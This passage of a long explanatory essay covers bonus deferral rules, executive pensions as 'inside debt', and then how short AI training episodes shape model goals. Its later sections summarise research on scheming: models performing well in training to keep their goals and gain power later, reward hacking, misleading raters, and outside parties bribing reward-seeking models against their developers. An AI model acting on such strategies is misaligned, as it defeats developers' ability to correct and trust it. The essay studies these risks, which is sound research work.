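After the 2008 financial crisis, governments began regulating the timing of bankers' pay, which boards had previously set. A trader or lending executive can earn a large bonus on a loan years before the borrower defaults. If the bank defers part of the bonus, it can refuse to pay that part when the loss appears. European Union law requires banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff whose decisions materially affect the bank's risks, for at least four years, or five for senior managers at large banks.

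The United Kingdom had been stricter with its highest-paid senior managers. They waited up to seven years for the last part of a bonus, and up to another year before they could sell any shares included in it. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the total wait to four years. The PRA's news release (2025) described the change as a reduction from eight years to four, but the regulators also changed how much banks must defer and when they can start paying it.

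Take a bonus of £1 million. Under the old rules, the bank had to defer 60% of it and could pay none of that before the third year. The new rules require it to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000, and it can begin paying after one year. If the bank defers no more than it must and pays in equal parts, a highly paid senior manager receives:

| Time after the award | Old rules | New rules |
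|---|---|---|
| At once | £400,000 | £532,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | nothing | £117,000 each year |
| Years 3 and 4 | £120,000 each year | £117,000 each year |
| Years 5 to 7 | £120,000 each year | nothing |

The average wait for a pound of the bonus falls from 3.0 years to about 1.2, a larger cut than the headline figure suggests. If she earns the same bonus every year, the total the bank is holding back just before each year's payments falls from £3 million to £1.17 million. These figures leave out the extra time she had to keep shares.

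### Why the regulators chose four years

The regulators had first proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers. Some respondents asked for three years, and one supplied data indicating that many problems had emerged by then. But the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that, in the PRA's own analysis, 70% of bad outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision that led to them, and less than half within three. On those figures, a fourth year of deferral covers at least another fifth of these outcomes.

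The earlier example of a hidden loss assumed that each year of delay makes a bonus worth 5% less to the person waiting. On that assumption, a seven-year wait is cheaper for the bank than a four-year one only if more than about 82% of losses are known by the seventh year. The case for four years therefore depends on how many of the 30% of losses still hidden after four years surface by the seventh.

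The 70% may also be too high, because an analysis of discovered problems can't include those that nobody has found yet, which are likely to be the slowest to emerge. On the other hand, deferral starts when the bank awards the bonus, often months after the decision, so a four-year deferral ends somewhat more than four years after the decision.

Gradual payment weakens the protection further. If a problem comes to light between the third and fourth years, only £117,000 of that £1 million bonus is still unpaid. The PRA replies that banks can reduce the person's bonuses from other years, and that it expects them to stop payments while they investigate. Banks can also use clawback, the recovery of pay already awarded. Reducing other bonuses works best for someone still at the bank, because a person who left two years ago may have little unpaid money to lose.

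The regulators gave competitiveness as their main reason for the change. Long deferral made British banks less attractive employers than banks in countries that required shorter deferral, and respondents said a shorter period would help them recruit.

The regulators also argued that shorter deferral could improve safety. Banks had been moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which they can't withhold when a loss appears. If shorter deferral makes bonuses more attractive, banks may move some of that pay back into bonuses, where they could withhold it. This could happen, especially since the UK removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, but the shift would have to be very large to offset the shorter deferral. In the example, the yearly bonus would have to rise from £1 million to about £2.2 million for the bank to hold back £3 million again.

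The discovery times show when a bank could still withhold pay, but not whether that prospect makes bankers more careful. The 2025 change may help answer this, because banks may also apply the new schedule to bonuses they awarded in earlier years and have not yet paid. As with FAS 123-R, some people could suddenly be released from a wait they had expected. Researchers could compare highly paid senior managers, whose minimum deferral fell by three years, with less senior staff at the same banks, whose deferral changed much less. They would again have to account for each bank's choice of whether to shorten deferral on existing awards.

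### The case for five years

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers listed companies in general, recommends a combined vesting and holding period of at least five years for executives' long-term share awards. A company that sets a shorter period must explain why. Institutional Shareholder Services has the same five-year standard, and companies commonly meet it with three years of vesting followed by two of holding.

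In the simple model of a manager who cancels a project, the two extra years mean that fewer cuts benefit her. Suppose a company grants an executive the same number of shares every year, vesting in three equal yearly parts, and she sells them as soon as she can. Each March she sells half of the shares she owns, so she gains from any cut that costs less than a dollar later for each dollar it adds now. If she must hold each part for another two years, she sells only a quarter of her shares each March and gains only from cuts that cost less than about 33 cents per dollar added.

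No study of an outside change has directly tested whether five-year vesting is better than three-year vesting. FAS 123-R removed vesting periods altogether, so it supports having a vesting period but can't show how long it should be. The close votes are the best evidence for longer incentives, and they support moving more pay into shares and long-term plans. A board acting on that evidence could start by moving some of the cash bonus into these before it lengthens the vesting schedule.

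The departures after FAS 123-R also matter for how a company divides a five-year period between vesting and holding. An executive who resigns during a holding period keeps her shares, so three years of vesting followed by two of holding should do less to retain her than five years of vesting. In Laux's model, however, the combination would also give a new chief executive less reason to chase early results.

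## Pensions and deferred pay as a stake in the firm's solvency

A bank that defers a bonus can refuse to pay it when a loss comes to light. Executives can also lose pensions and deferred pay without anyone deciding to withhold them, because a company that fails may not have enough left to pay what it owes. Economists call these debts to executives "inside debt". Like unvested shares, inside debt gives executives a reason to care about what happens years later. But shares become more valuable the better the company does, while a fixed pension pays the same amount as long as the company survives.

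### How shareholders can gain from a losing gamble

Suppose a company must repay $100 million next year. If it carries on as usual, its assets will be worth $110 million. It could instead bet on a project that leaves it with either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability:

| $ million | Carrying on | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
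| Shareholders keep | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 160 | 40 | 100 |

The gamble loses $10 million on average but triples shareholders' expected payoff, because they keep everything above the debt if it succeeds and the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. A manager whose wealth is all in shares would take the gamble, a choice economists call risk-shifting.

The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2016) gives the example of RadioShack, an electronics retailer whose chief executive had no debt-like pay. The company was already in serious financial trouble when it spent $4 million on an advertisement during the 2014 Super Bowl. Its shares rose 12% the next morning, and it declared bankruptcy a year later. The case illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, since a struggling retailer might buy such an advertisement regardless of how it pays its chief executive.

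Lenders expect risk-shifting and charge more interest to cover it, so shareholders pay for it. Shareholders would benefit from convincing lenders that the manager won't gamble. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling suggested that a manager could hold the company's debt and shares in the same proportions in which the company had issued them. She would then own the same fraction of the debt as of the shares, so she would gain only from decisions that raised the company's total value.

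An executive pension can serve as that debt. The large pensions of American chief executives are mostly unfunded and unsecured, meaning the company has not set aside money or pledged property to cover them. In a bankruptcy, the executive ranks with the other unsecured creditors.

### Relative leverage

Researchers measure how closely an executive's holdings match the company's financing by her relative leverage, which is her ratio of debt claims to equity divided by the company's ratio:

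$$k = \frac{D_{\text{exec}}/E_{\text{exec}}}{D_{\text{firm}}/E_{\text{firm}}}$$

Suppose a company has $4 billion of debt and $10 billion of equity. Its chief executive holds $20 million of that equity, or 0.2%, and a pension worth $5 million. Her ratio of pension to equity is 0.25 and the company's ratio of debt to equity is 0.4, so her relative leverage, the first ratio divided by the second, is 0.625.

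Now suppose a gamble would add $100 million to the value of the equity and take $150 million from the value of the debt. If her pension ranks equally with the company's other debt, it loses the same fraction of its value. She would gain $200,000 on her shares and lose $187,500 on her pension, so she would accept the gamble for a net gain of $12,500. With a pension of $8 million, she would lose $300,000 on it and $100,000 overall, so she would refuse.

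A larger pension isn't always better for the company. The last column below shows her gain from a sound project, one that adds $150 million to the equity and takes $100 million from the debt:

| Pension | Relative leverage | Her gain from the gamble | Her gain from the sound project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.625 | $12,500 | $175,000 |
| $8 million | 1 | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| $16 million | 2 | −$400,000 | −$100,000 |

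A manager with $16 million at stake turns down a project that would make the company $50 million more valuable. Jensen and Meckling warned that too much inside debt could make managers overcautious in this way.

### Why it matters how much creditors recover

Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, explain why a pension discourages gambling better than a simpler scheme, a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent. The bonus depends only on whether the company goes bankrupt, while the value of a pension also depends on how much is left for creditors if it does.

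In an article about the model, Edmans compares a bankruptcy in which creditors recover 80 cents per dollar with one in which they recover 10. Suppose an executive can close a failing company in an orderly way, which would pay creditors 80 cents, or take a gamble that has a 20% chance of saving it but leaves creditors 10 cents if it fails. If she has a solvency bonus, she gambles, because closing the company would certainly cost her the bonus. If she has a pension instead, she can expect 80 cents per dollar from closing the company and only 28 cents from the gamble, so she closes it.

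Edmans and Liu recommend a relative leverage below 1 in most cases, which means the executive holds proportionately more equity than debt. Her pay also has to motivate her to work hard, and her effort usually does more for the shares than for the debt. The exception is a company where her effort mainly raises what creditors would recover, for example by selling off side businesses.

A company can also link pay to its debt without a pension. According to Edmans, the insurer AIG announced after the financial crisis that 80% of its executives' bonuses would depend on the price of its bonds and 20% on its share price.

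### Pensions grow as chief executives age

In *Pay Me Later*, Sundaram and Yermack (2007) calculated the pensions of chief executives at 237 large American companies and found that the pensions' yearly growth made up about 10% of the executives' pay. General Electric owed Jack Welch $170 million in pension and deferred pay when he retired, according to an earlier draft (Sundaram and Yermack, 2005), which covers 1996 to 2002. Even so, he held so much equity that the ratio of what the company owed him to his equity never exceeded 0.27 in his last nine years there, well below the company's own debt-to-equity ratio.

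Chief executives' stakes in their firms shift towards debt with age. In the draft, the average pension was worth $1.5 million for chief executives aged 51 and more than $10 million for those aged 65. Relative leverage was above 1 for 7% of those aged 51 to 55 and 22% of those aged 61 to 65.

Sundaram and Yermack measured the risk of failure by distance to default, roughly the number of standard deviations a company's value would have to fall before it defaulted. The distance was 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations greater at companies where the chief executive's relative leverage was above 1. For a company whose value has a standard deviation of 20% a year, that means its value could fall a further 6% to 8% before it defaulted.

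The company's own borrowing complicates this result. A company with little debt is far from default however it pays its chief executive, and its low debt-to-equity ratio is easier for her own debt-to-equity ratio to exceed. Researchers can adjust for borrowing, but a cautious executive might keep the company's borrowing low to protect her pension, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect they are looking for. Age raises a similar problem, because large pensions belong mostly to people who have spent decades at one company, and companies where people stay that long tend to be stable.

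### What investors did when they saw the pensions

Until 2007, investors had little information about the value of top executives' pensions and deferred pay. New rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission then required companies to publish these amounts for each top executive, and most large companies did so in March of that year. Wei and Yermack (2011), in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, used the disclosures to study how investors valued these holdings, known as inside debt. At companies that revealed large holdings, bond prices rose, share prices fell, and both became less volatile.

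A draft by Wei and Yermack (2009) covers 231 non-financial companies with 911 bonds. The median chief executive had $5 million of inside debt and $19.5 million of equity, close to the first case in the worked example, and 45% of chief executives had a relative leverage above 1. The figure in Sundaram and Yermack's draft was 13%, partly because they left out deferred pay and included chief executives who had no pension.

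The evidence on bonds is stronger than the evidence on shares. Over the two days from each disclosure, bonds gained value where relative leverage was above 1 and lost value where it was below. Share prices showed no clear movement in the same comparison. They fell only in a regression, where higher relative leverage went with lower share returns among chief executives whose relative leverage was above 1. In that range, shareholders lost more than bondholders gained, so the total value of the companies fell, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

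The timing makes these results more convincing than a comparison of companies with large and small pensions. If investors regarded companies with large pensions as safe, their bonds should have had lower yields all along. In the monthly estimates, relative leverage had no significant relation to bond yields before March 2007, but afterwards, among companies with relative leverage above 1, a higher ratio went with lower yields. The relation grew stronger each month until the data ended in August 2007. Credit markets were coming under strain that summer, so some of this growth may reflect investors moving towards safe companies in general.

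The study measures what investors expected executives to do, and those investors could have been wrong. LexBlog's *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt* (2024) describes another study, in which insiders bought more of their company's shares when the chief executive had more inside debt relative to equity. If a large pension lowered the value of the shares, well-informed insiders should have been less keen to buy them. The insiders may have thought other investors had marked the shares down too far, or they may have liked the lower risk.

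### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks borrow far more than other companies relative to their equity, so creditors can bear more of the loss when a gamble fails. Lenders also do less to restrain banks' risk-taking, since insured depositors have little reason to demand more interest from a risky bank.

In *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, Van Bekkum (2016) studied 319 American banks between July 2007 and March 2009. Banks whose chief executives and chief financial officers had more inside debt at the end of 2006 lost less of their market value and had less volatile shares. They also had fewer bad property loans, relied less on short-term market borrowing and did more traditional banking.

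Before the crisis, banks with little inside debt gained significantly more market value than the others. An investor looking at share returns might have concluded in 2006 that large pensions were holding banks back, and in 2009 that those pensions had protected the banks. Van Bekkum doesn't claim to show which kind of bank served society better over the whole period.

Researchers disagree about how far incentives explain the banks' losses. Van Bekkum cites a 2011 study by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, which found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders'. If anything, those banks did worse. This fits risk-shifting, since shareholders can gain from gambles, but it also fits the simpler explanation that executives misjudged the risks and lost a lot of their own money. A larger pension makes an executive avoid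 dangers she recognises, so it would have done little to prevent losses that nobody at the bank foresaw.

Banks choose their executives' pensions, just as companies choose vesting periods, so cautious banks may offer more generous pensions. Van Bekkum reports that the result held in an analysis using an instrument for inside debt, but a convincing instrument is hard to find. This evidence includes no event comparable to the accounting change that led companies to accelerate vesting.

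### Pensions that executives can protect

The worked example assumed that the executive's pension would lose value along with the company's other debt. In *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay*, Jackson and Honigsberg (2014) examined the retirement pay terms of thousands of executives and found that this assumption is often false.

More than a third of the executives appeared to have all their retirement benefits invested in the company's own shares. If the executive with the $8 million pension did this, she would in effect have $28 million of equity and no debt. The gamble would then earn her $280,000 instead of costing her $100,000.

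More than a fifth of executives received all their deferred pay in the year they left, and the median executive received all of it within three years. If the company issues a ten-year bond just before that executive retires, the bondholders still bear the risk of default for seven years after her last payment. Payouts tended to be faster at riskier companies, and executives who had chosen gradual payouts could often speed them up if the company got into trouble.

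Some companies have protected executives' pensions from creditors in a bankruptcy by using a secular trust, a rare device that Sundaram and Yermack describe. The chief executives of Delta Air Lines and of AMR, the parent of American Airlines, lost their jobs in 2003 and 2004 after disclosing that they had set up such trusts for themselves and other top managers. An executive with her $8 million in a secular trust would gain $200,000 from the gamble and lose nothing.

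Because of these arrangements, published totals can overstate how much executives stand to lose. The research may still be useful, because if much of what researchers count as inside debt isn't at risk, the part that is may have a stronger effect than the averages suggest. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong, 2014) separates the types of inside debt. Supplemental pensions for executives are often unfunded and unsecured, whereas ordinary staff pensions have some protection. Executives can often withdraw other deferred pay before they retire.

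The distinction matters more now than it did in 2007, because many American companies have since closed their traditional pensions to new members or stopped the benefits from growing. Deferred pay therefore likely makes up more of the remaining inside debt, and executives can more easily hold it in shares or take it out early. The results for 1996 to 2009 may not apply well to a chief executive appointed today.

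### Caution and long-term investment

A pension of $500,000 a year pays the same whether the company invents a profitable drug or merely stays in business. It gives the executive a reason, perhaps for decades, to keep the company solvent, but no share in the rewards of a project that succeeds after ten years. If the project also makes bankruptcy more likely, a large pension gives the executive a reason to reject it.

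Cassell, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Seeking safety*, found this kind of caution in companies' decisions. Where chief executives had more inside debt, companies later spent less on research, borrowed less, operated in more lines of business and kept more of their assets in easily sold forms. Their share prices also varied less. As with the cuts around vesting dates, the lower research spending may or may not have harmed the companies.

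In a doctoral thesis, Manu O'Uiha (2022) found that companies with more inside debt made fewer cuts to research and marketing. Inside debt may reduce the short-term cuts that studies of vesting look for, while also discouraging ambitious projects from the start. An executive protecting her pension might approve a modest research budget and then have little reason to cut it to lift this quarter's share price.

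The two kinds of behaviour are easiest to confuse when an executive is close to retirement. Sundaram and Yermack point to earlier studies of chief executives who cut research spending in their last years to raise profits and earn larger bonuses. An executive guarding her pension might make the same cuts to keep the company safe.

A pension that makes an executive wary of bankruptcy may also reward her for raising this year's profit, because the usual formula depends on her average salary and bonus over her final three or five years. On Sundaram and Yermack's assumptions, an extra dollar of cash pay adds about 48 cents to the value of a 55-year-old's pension and about $1.10 to that of a 65-year-old. If the older executive earns a $100,000 bonus by cutting research to raise profit, the value of her pension rises by about $110,000, which more than doubles her reward.

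## Arguments about what short training episodes teach an AI model

An executive's pension may depend only on her last few years' pay. AI training also scores only what happens within a limited period, but researchers disagree about what a model learns from that limit. Some worry that a model trained on short tasks will neglect everything that happens after it is scored, while others worry that it will pursue distant outcomes that its training never scored.

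### Four meanings of "short-term"

A coding agent can be short-term in four ways. Its episodes can be short, perhaps 80 steps. Its training can discount later rewards within the episode. Its policy may plan only a step or two ahead. And the model may care only about near outcomes. Here, a model "cares about" an outcome if its choices reliably favour that outcome, even in situations unlike training.

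A developer who limits episodes to 80 steps fixes only their length. She sets the discount factor separately, and she doesn't directly set how far ahead the model plans or how far into the future it cares about outcomes. Those last two can also differ. A chess program may calculate twenty moves ahead and have no preferences about what happens after the game. A coding agent may write comments that help maintainers next year simply because the human code it learned from contains comments.

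A model trained with a discount factor of 0 can still behave far-sightedly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict text one small piece at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes from how much it values outcomes at different times.

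### Discounting and the end of the episode

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 now and costs 2 after $d$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its total value in training is

$$1 - 2\gamma^d$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the total is negative for delays of up to 68 steps. At 69 steps the discounted cost is slightly less than 1, so the total is positive and the action looks good. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the action looks good once the delay reaches 7 steps, and with $\gamma$ at 0.999 once it reaches 693. With $\gamma$ at 1 it never looks good, as long as the cost falls within the episode.

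Suppose the episode ends after 50 steps and the agent takes the action at the start. If the penalty comes after 30 steps, the total with $\gamma$ at 0.99 is about −0.48, and training discourages the action. If the penalty comes after 60 steps, the total is +1 at any discount factor, because the episode ends before the penalty arrives.

The closer an action is to the end of an episode, the fewer of its later penalties count against the agent. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simple game. An agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once but a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. If the agent can't tell how much time is left, its best policy is never to jump. A language-model agent can often tell, because its input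 includes everything it has done so far.

### Estimating what comes after the cut-off

Some tasks have no natural end, and developers stop each episode after a fixed time only to give the agent more varied experience. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of the rewards the agent would have gone on to earn. For an episode of $T$ steps, the total becomes

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1} + \gamma^T\,\hat v(s_T)$$

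where $s_T$ is the situation at the cut-off and $\hat v(s_T)$ is the estimated value of everything that follows. In the example with a cost after 60 steps, an accurate estimate at step 50 is $-2 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −1.81. Discounted back to the start it is −1.09, so the action's total falls from +1 to −0.09. That is the same total as in an episode long enough to include the cost.

An agent can learn such estimates even though no single episode covers the whole period. In one of the study's tests, an agent moves around a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, and each episode lasts three steps. An agent that starts far from the larger goal can't reach it in time. But episodes start on random squares, some close to that goal, so the agent first learns that the nearby squares are valuable, then that the squares leading to them are valuable, and so on. The agent learned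 to head for the larger goal from anywhere on the grid.

The estimate made a large difference for a simulated hopping robot. Pardo and colleagues first trained the robot without it, on 300-step episodes, and told the robot how much time was left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a "photo finish" that gained distance but would have led to a fall. When they used the estimate, with episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

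The method depends on reliable predictions, and those require enough exploration. If every episode on the grid started in the corner farthest from the larger goal, the agent would never reach that goal, and the estimate would leave it out. An estimate can also fail when situations with different futures look the same at the cut-off, because the agent then learns only their average value.

In the earlier example of the date-reading code, an agent could learn how much upkeep a repair needs only if some training episodes began with old repairs and scored the work of changing them. Pardo and colleagues use an estimate of later rewards when a time limit interrupts a task. But an agent that submits a repair has finished its task, so their method would give everything afterwards a value of zero. Golubev and colleagues trained their coding agent without any such estimate.

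### How far the pressure reaches

An estimate at the cut-off changes what training rewards, but may not change the model's goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines how the two can differ and distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training pressures the model to take consequences into account. This period is often much shorter than the whole of training, and it can't be longer. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the limit is six months, because events after 1 July can't affect how training changes the model.

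The incentivized episode usually matches the evaluation window, but it can be longer. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent either takes a reward of 1 each day or gives 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, some training methods teach the agent to take the 1, as one might expect. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, a method called Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave the 10 about 90% of the time.

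Q-learning tracks the average reward for each choice. If an agent tends to repeat its choices, days of giving mostly follow other days of giving and average nearly 10, while days of taking mostly follow days of taking and average little more than 1. Giving therefore looks like the better choice, although it never raises the reward on the day the agent does it. A developer has to examine the training method as well as the boundaries between episodes to know how far into the future an action's effects can influence training.

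Training does not directly push a model towards any goal concerning what happens after the period over which it rewards the model. Carlsmith calls such a goal a beyond-episode goal. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in ten-minute episodes. A model whose goal is to collect coins over all time could collect the same number in training as one whose goal is to collect coins in the next ten minutes.

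Training also discourages such a goal whenever pursuing it lowers the current score. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and uses them to write a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The letter might improve the chance of an eventual solution, but it earns a poor score, so training makes similar letters less likely.

### How a longer goal could arise

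Despite this pressure, Carlsmith thinks beyond-episode goals could arise by generalisation, when a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. Goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has learned to solve maths problems within five minutes may still favour a solution that takes six minutes. Making it indifferent to later solutions would take extra work, and developers may not know how.

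Models may also measure time differently from people. An agent with a budget of 100 clicks might learn to finish within 100 clicks, but the limit gives it no reason to ignore what happens next month. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because only a limit in calendar time would confine a goal to the episode.

Carlsmith's argument is strongest for goals about results in the world. A model that favours honest answers may have no goal about what happens afterwards. He also considers whether a model might reflect on a jumble of learned habits and arrive at one consistent long-term goal, as some people do. He is cautious about this comparison, since many people never reflect like this and many who do still choose near-term goals.

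Training on longer tasks may raise the risk. A model that learns from month-long episodes gets more practice at predicting distant consequences, and Carlsmith suggests that a longer-term goal could build on that practice. He also suspects such a model would be more likely to extend its goals into the indefinite future, but admits he can't justify this intuition. Still, rewarding results after a month doesn't directly push a model towards goals about the next century.

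### How a model with a longer goal could score well

A longer-term goal can survive training most simply if it never conflicts with the score. If collecting coins now is also the best way to collect coins over all time, training has nothing to correct. Even if the goal and the score conflict slightly, imperfect training may leave the goal in place.

Developers can deliberately create conflicts by offering the model fewer coins in this episode in return for many more later, then training it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model has situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. A model with that understanding could turn down the trade to keep training from changing its goal.

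Carlsmith calls it "scheming" when a model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. In 2023 he estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would arise in a model that is slightly better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. This figure is his personal judgement of the chance that the model would both have a goal extending beyond the training episode and treat good scores as a way to gain power.

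That strategy might not work. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely and bad stacking less likely. By the end he may love bricks and care less about charity. Training could change a model's goals in the same way, even while the model scores well. Training could also favour a model that simply does the task and spends no effort on strategy.

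### Short episodes that aim at distant results

Developers may also deliberately create goals that extend beyond the episode. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for the result of each attempt. It could instead run episodes as short as five minutes and have a supervisor rate each action by how much she expects it to add to that profit. If she judges well enough, Carlsmith argues, the best-scoring policy may be one that really pursues long-term profit. But the model might also learn to favour whatever impresses the supervisor.

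The ratings may not show which long-term goal the model has learned. A supervisor might recognise a plan that will make the company successful in three years without noticing that it will also harm other people. A score based on the results after three years could reflect that harm. Carlsmith warns that this uncertainty makes it easier to instil the wrong long-term goal by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues use similar ratings to limit what training encourages. They prove that under their method, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only its current situation and the current reward and rating. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the episode. Their method therefore removes a reason to prepare a reward hack several steps ahead, though the agent could still gain by misleading the person who rates the current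 step.

Farquhar and colleagues' proof concerns incentives, but a model can acquire goals that its incentives don't require. They acknowledge that if developers give a model a particular character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Their method thus removes one source of far-sighted misbehaviour but leaves open the routes by which Carlsmith thinks longer-term goals could arise.

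### Neglecting what happens after the score

The opposite failure can occur in a model that has no hidden goal and is unaware of being trained. If nothing that happens after scoring affects the model's parameters, training doesn't maintain behaviour that protects later outcomes, and it tends to remove such behaviour where it lowers the score.

For example, a model might make ten attempts at the date bug, with a deduction for using too many steps. In two attempts it quickly inserts a special case and scores 1. In a third it reorganises the code to make it easier to extend, but takes longer and scores 0.6. The other seven attempts fail and score 0. The average is 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.41. The method Golubev and colleagues used gives each quick repair a value of about +1.8 and the reorganisation about +0.8. Training makes all three more likely, but reinforces each quick repair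 more than twice as strongly as the reorganisation.

The effect becomes stronger as the model improves. If nine attempts use the quick repair and score 1, and one uses the careful repair and scores 0.6, the average is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.12. The careful repair then gets a value of −3, so training makes it less likely, even though it works and would save the maintainers years of trouble.

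The size of the problem depends on how much extra time or effort care takes within the episode. If the careful repair took no more steps than the quick one, all successful attempts would score the same, and the model could keep good habits learned from human programmers. Neglect is therefore most likely where protecting the future takes time or effort that lowers the score, as testing, documentation and asking for permission often do.

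This is the same pressure that Carlsmith hopes will remove dangerous long-term goals. It works against any sacrifice of the current score for a later benefit, whether power for the model or readable code for a maintainer. Training a model to refuse all such trades could make it less likely to scheme but more careless about the future. Yet Carlsmith notes that developers want models to keep some concern for the future, such as refusing to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for ten years.

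One reply to the worry about neglect is that training a model on a score doesn't make it care about the score. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, much as a tasty meal with friends makes the decisions behind it more likely next time. A coding agent could therefore come to favour working software over high marks. This is a good reason not to assume that every model cares only about its score, but training still makes the careful repair less likely, whatever the model cares about.

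With good supervision, a model that cares only about the near future could still do useful long-term work. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares only about the rating of its next suggestion, working for someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. She couldn't devise the plan herself, but she can recognise a good next step. If she judges well, the model's best way to earn a high rating is to suggest steps that lead to the money.

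That solution depends on the supervisor recognising a good step before seeing its consequences. An experienced programmer can often see that a special case will cause trouble, so she could rate the careful repair higher. She would find it much harder to judge advice whose effects depend on how thousands of people respond. When supervisors can't foresee a harm, they reward plans that merely look good.

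### Models that seek the score

More recent arguments focus on models that do pursue their scores. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Both motives can produce the same high scores, but the first can lead a model to neglect whatever the grader doesn't check, while the second is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming.

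Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers also apply to several related kinds of model. One kind seeks the best return on a single action rather than on the whole episode, but would usually behave like a reward-seeker. Knowing that a model seeks reward is therefore not enough to determine how far ahead it looks for that reward.

A model that cares only about its score may respond to rewards promised for after the episode, even though rewards within the episode shaped it. In a separate essay, Redwood Research calls it "worryingly likely" that people or other AI systems could influence such reward-seekers from a distance. A hostile country might promise to reward a model later for helping it now. Developers might promise to judge today's actions in the future, with the help of far more capable AI. If such promises work, developers could use them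 to reduce neglect, but outsiders could use them to turn the model against its developers.

These possibilities make a model's choices hard to interpret. Suppose a developer offers a model a lower score now in return for a better result next year. A model that openly favours the later result accepts. A model that neglects the future refuses, but so does a model that favours a distant goal and expects training to change it if it accepts. The developer could tell the two refusing models apart by making the offer when the choice has no effect on training, but only if the model believes her when she says so.

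## Training experiments on reward timing and foresight

Much simpler learners can face a similar choice, where taking a lower reward now leads to a higher one later. If training counts only the present reward, a learner should choose the higher reward now. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that some learners choose the lower reward now anyway, depending on the training method.

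### Learners that gave up reward for the next step

In Krueger and colleagues' game, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner gets 0 points a step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it never does. With the discount factor set to 0, learners trained with a standard reinforcement learning method almost never cooperated.

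The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of high-scoring ones. This outer loop compares rewards on a single step. But a learner that usually cooperates has probably cooperated on the step before, which adds a point to its reward on the step being compared. It scores 0, while a learner that usually refuses scores −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Many groups ended up cooperating, especially large ones and those with frequent copying.

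In three of five runs, Q-learning produced lasting cooperation without an outer loop, as in the earlier example of an agent that gives 10 to the next day's agent.

Krueger and colleagues found a remedy they call context swapping. They moved every learner to a different copy of the game after each step, so the extra point went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation then fell close to its original level, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

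The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender predicted which articles readers would click. Readers grew more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who disliked its choices visited less often. A recommender could therefore improve its score by learning what readers liked or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners couldn't improve their scores by ending up with more predictable readers. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in readers into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how much real services change their readers.

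Each learner in the game had one adjustable number, and few developers train language models with population-based training. But a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best results a month later is running an outer loop by hand. This selection can favour behaviour that improves results after the episode ends, even if no model was rewarded for it in training.

### Shorter and longer lessons for language models

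Later experiments have looked for short-sightedness in language models. These models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In ordinary training, an error on a later token can change how the model processes earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared this with "myopic" training, which removes that influence. On an artificial task, a model learned to prepare information at one token that it would need only later. On ordinary text, such preparation seemed to matter little, because the work that helped with the next token also helped with later ones. This overlap can make a model look far-sighted. Preparing for later tokens mattered more in larger models.

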